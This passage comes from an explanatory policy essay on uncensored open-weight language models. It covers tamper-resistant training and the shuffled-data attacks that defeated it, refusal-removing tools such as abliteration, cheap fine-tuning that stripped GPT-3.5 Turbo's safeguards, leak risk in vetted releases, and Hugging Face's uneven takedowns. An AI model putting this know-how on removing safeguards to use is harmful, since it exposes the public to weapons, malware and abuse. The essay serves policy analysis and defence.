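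H(A(θ)) + λL(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, A(θ) for the parameters after the simulated attack, H for how well the attacked model does the harmful task, L for the original model's errors on ordinary tasks, and λ for how much those errors count.

Developers can train a model to resist tampering by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training, but they can only simulate attacks they think of. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version of this method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues then tested it and a similar method, and found that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat the protection. These results don't rule out a sturdier method, but they give good reason to distrust any claim of tamper resistance that only its inventors have tested.

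Such protection shows no sign of holding in models in public use. NPR reports that an automated tool can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. The maker of one altered version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face reports that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. In results from 2025 and 2026, data filtering has held up much better than refusal training, but the evidence for filtering covers one subject and fairly small models.

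Honest operators are easier to help because they want to keep the model's refusals and can cooperate. The role-play training method from Zhao and colleagues, for example, avoided much of the usual loss of refusals. A base-model developer could publish such a method with the weights, along with a test to check the result. An attacker would ignore it, but a police academy that only wants a simulated driver to be angrier would not have to work out for itself how to protect the refusals.

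True tamper resistance could cause problems for that academy, because a model built to resist retraining on weapons might also be harder to train to talk like a frightened motorist. Developers should test how well a model can be fine-tuned for ordinary uses as well as how well it withstands attacks, and report both results.

### Giving weights only to vetted institutions

A developer could also publish only the ordinary version of a model and give a less restricted version to selected institutions under contract. Unlike customers with modified access to a hosted model, these institutions would hold the weights. As with any local copy, this would give them privacy but remove outside oversight.

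Two early releases show how restricted access can work out. In 2019 OpenAI shared the largest version of GPT-2 with four research organisations under legal agreements before publishing it. One of them, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, tested how well fine-tuned versions imitated extremist propaganda, which is close to what a prevention unit might want to simulate. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Neither model had a safer public version, so neither release tested the full proposal. EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, comes closer, but it is a business with its own customers, not a scheme open to clinics and universities.

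The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each institution has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

for n institutions. That is about 10% for ten institutions and 87% for 200. A scheme wide enough to include small academies and crisis charities would have to assume that the model will get out.

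The developer can still limit the harm from a leak by building a version that plays violent and suicidal characters but lacks weapons knowledge. Such a version would give a thief little that is not already public. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, wants something similar. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of Transformer's article, he calls for research into customising models without removing every safeguard, as a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits. If such a version is safe enough to leak, a developer may fairly question the need for vetting. Vetting would then mainly serve to record who has the model, and a simple sign-up page might do that as well.

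### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face is the largest source of uncensored models, and its rules affect far more people than any single developer's. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said the platform had more than 3 million models and promised that it would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". Nvidia sells the graphics cards people use to run these models, so it has a commercial interest in a large and varied supply.

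Hugging Face's content policy does not ban uncensored models as such. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also forbids content that attempts to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that their content could help someone produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

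The ban on hacking tools depends largely on what a model is designed for, so a general uncensored model can comply if its maker claims no criminal purpose. The clause on terrorism and child abuse depends on what someone could do with the model and, read literally, could cover most models that never refuse. That clause would certainly matter to a prevention unit that wanted to share its simulated recruiter. The hostile driver should be allowed under both clauses.

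Stokel-Walker found little consistency in how Hugging Face applies these rules to its thousands of uncensored models. In early October, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same creator's other models stayed up, including another altered GLM-5.3, which users can download after accepting conditions. Models that other creators openly advertise for cyberattacks also stayed up, including one advertised as having produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and not others.

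In older statements, Hugging Face says it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, and it lets users flag models for review. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* accepts that openness reduces control over risk. The platform applied this approach in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Three days later, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay if its maker added warnings and switched off the features that let anyone try it with a click. Hugging Face later disabled access altogether. A social scientist could have used the model to simulate abusive users, so disabling access also removed a potential research tool.

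One option short of a general ban is for the platform to require people to sign in and accept conditions before downloading any model with its refusals removed. A legitimate operator would lose a few minutes and some anonymity, and the platform would have a record to consult after a crime. However, a criminal could give a false name or find one of the many copies.

The family tree of models that Lin and colleagues built could help a platform find the descendants of a model it has removed, even those with innocuous names. Some descendants will be harmless, as the general-purpose models in their count show, so a person should review the results before the platform removes any of them.

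Hosting platforms could automatically test what models do instead of relying on their descriptions. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image models on Hugging Face, found that seven of nine leading models would undress a person in a picture at a single request. Its researchers then built a prototype that automatically tests applications on the platform for this ability, showing that the approach is feasible. The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, describes existing scans for malicious code in model files. These scans protect the person who downloads a model but don't show what it will write.

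For text models, the main problems are computing time and interpreting the results. If a test of harmful requests takes ten minutes on one graphics card, testing 3 million models would take that card 57 years, but testing 6,500 would take about 45 days. A platform could therefore start with the models labelled uncensored and those with the most downloads. A high score would not show what a model is for, so a platform could sensibly remove models whose makers advertise them for crime and ask for a sign-in for the rest.

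Removal also sends some users elsewhere. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people, its users organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced the copies to Hugging Face. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms take down such models. Still, as the security expert Alan Woodward pointed out to Stokel-Walker, determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that is a long way from offering everyone the finished product. A takedown can deter casual or impulsive users, even if it barely slows committed ones.

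Takedowns would also make some research harder to repeat. The Voat simulation, for example, would be hard to rerun if the platform removed the uncensored model it used. A platform could keep such models available to identified researchers, which would amount to a vetted release run by the host.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

People who want to restrict open weights point out that nobody can recall them after release. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. She adds that developers lose control of these models once they publish them. In April 2026, researchers demonstrated models without safeguards to members of the US House of Representatives. The case for restriction is strongest for models that can find software flaws or help with biological weapons, because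 one user can harm many people. It is much weaker for a 3-billion-parameter model that plays a motorist in a simulation, and many copies of such models already exist.

Others would regulate what people do with models. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) is an early statement of this view. It draws on experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of both an open and a closed model. Using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, they undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with a few harmful examples that cost less than $0.20 to train on. No known remedy could guarantee protection for either kind of model. The brief therefore advised policymakers to oversee downstream use, share information and reduce risks, rather than focus on whether a model is open or closed.

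The advice suits a police academy, which a regulator can find and inspect, better than it suits an anonymous fraudster. The comparison between open and closed models is also dated, because a company that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model can still monitor it and shut it down. That difference already existed in 2024, but it matters more now that open models can write working exploits.

Defenders of local models mainly cite privacy and independence, and two events in summer 2026 strengthened their case. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers. A simulator that relied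 on either model would have stopped working that day, even for users in the US.

A month later, Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and hosted models blocked the company's own investigation. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, argued that the incident reversed the usual story because a closed model had launched the attack and an open one had helped the defence. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". These arguments support access to capable open models more strongly than they support models without refusals, because Hugging Face had reported using an ordinary open model. The company advised having a vetted local model ready before an emergency, which a clinic or academy can do without taking a side.

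Weidmann goes further and defends unrestricted models as a check on power. He told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only governments and large companies have such models. An academy can want a private simulator and some independence from its supplier without accepting that argument or believing that everyone should have a model that helps with any crime.

In 2026, governments mostly proposed regulating the most advanced models before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three American proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

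| Proposal | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm others |
| MONITOR Act, a Senate bill | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, a revised House bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

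An earlier Senate draft, which Stan describes, also included a power to block unsafe models. For open weights, this power is most useful before publication, because an order issued even a day later can't recall copies already made. The SAFE AI Act may therefore act too late, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. American law also has limited reach over developers abroad, so Z.ai or Alibaba could publish a model in China that an American regulator would have blocked in the United States.

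The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race with China* (2026) describes another bill, which would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This bill could affect operators sooner than the frontier bills, which are aimed at models far more powerful than one that simulates a driver. A police academy that built its simulator on Qwen might have to explain that choice to its chief constable or city council, even if the model had passed every test. If the academy kept its training data and test scenes separate from the model, it could reuse them to fine-tune and test a different base model.
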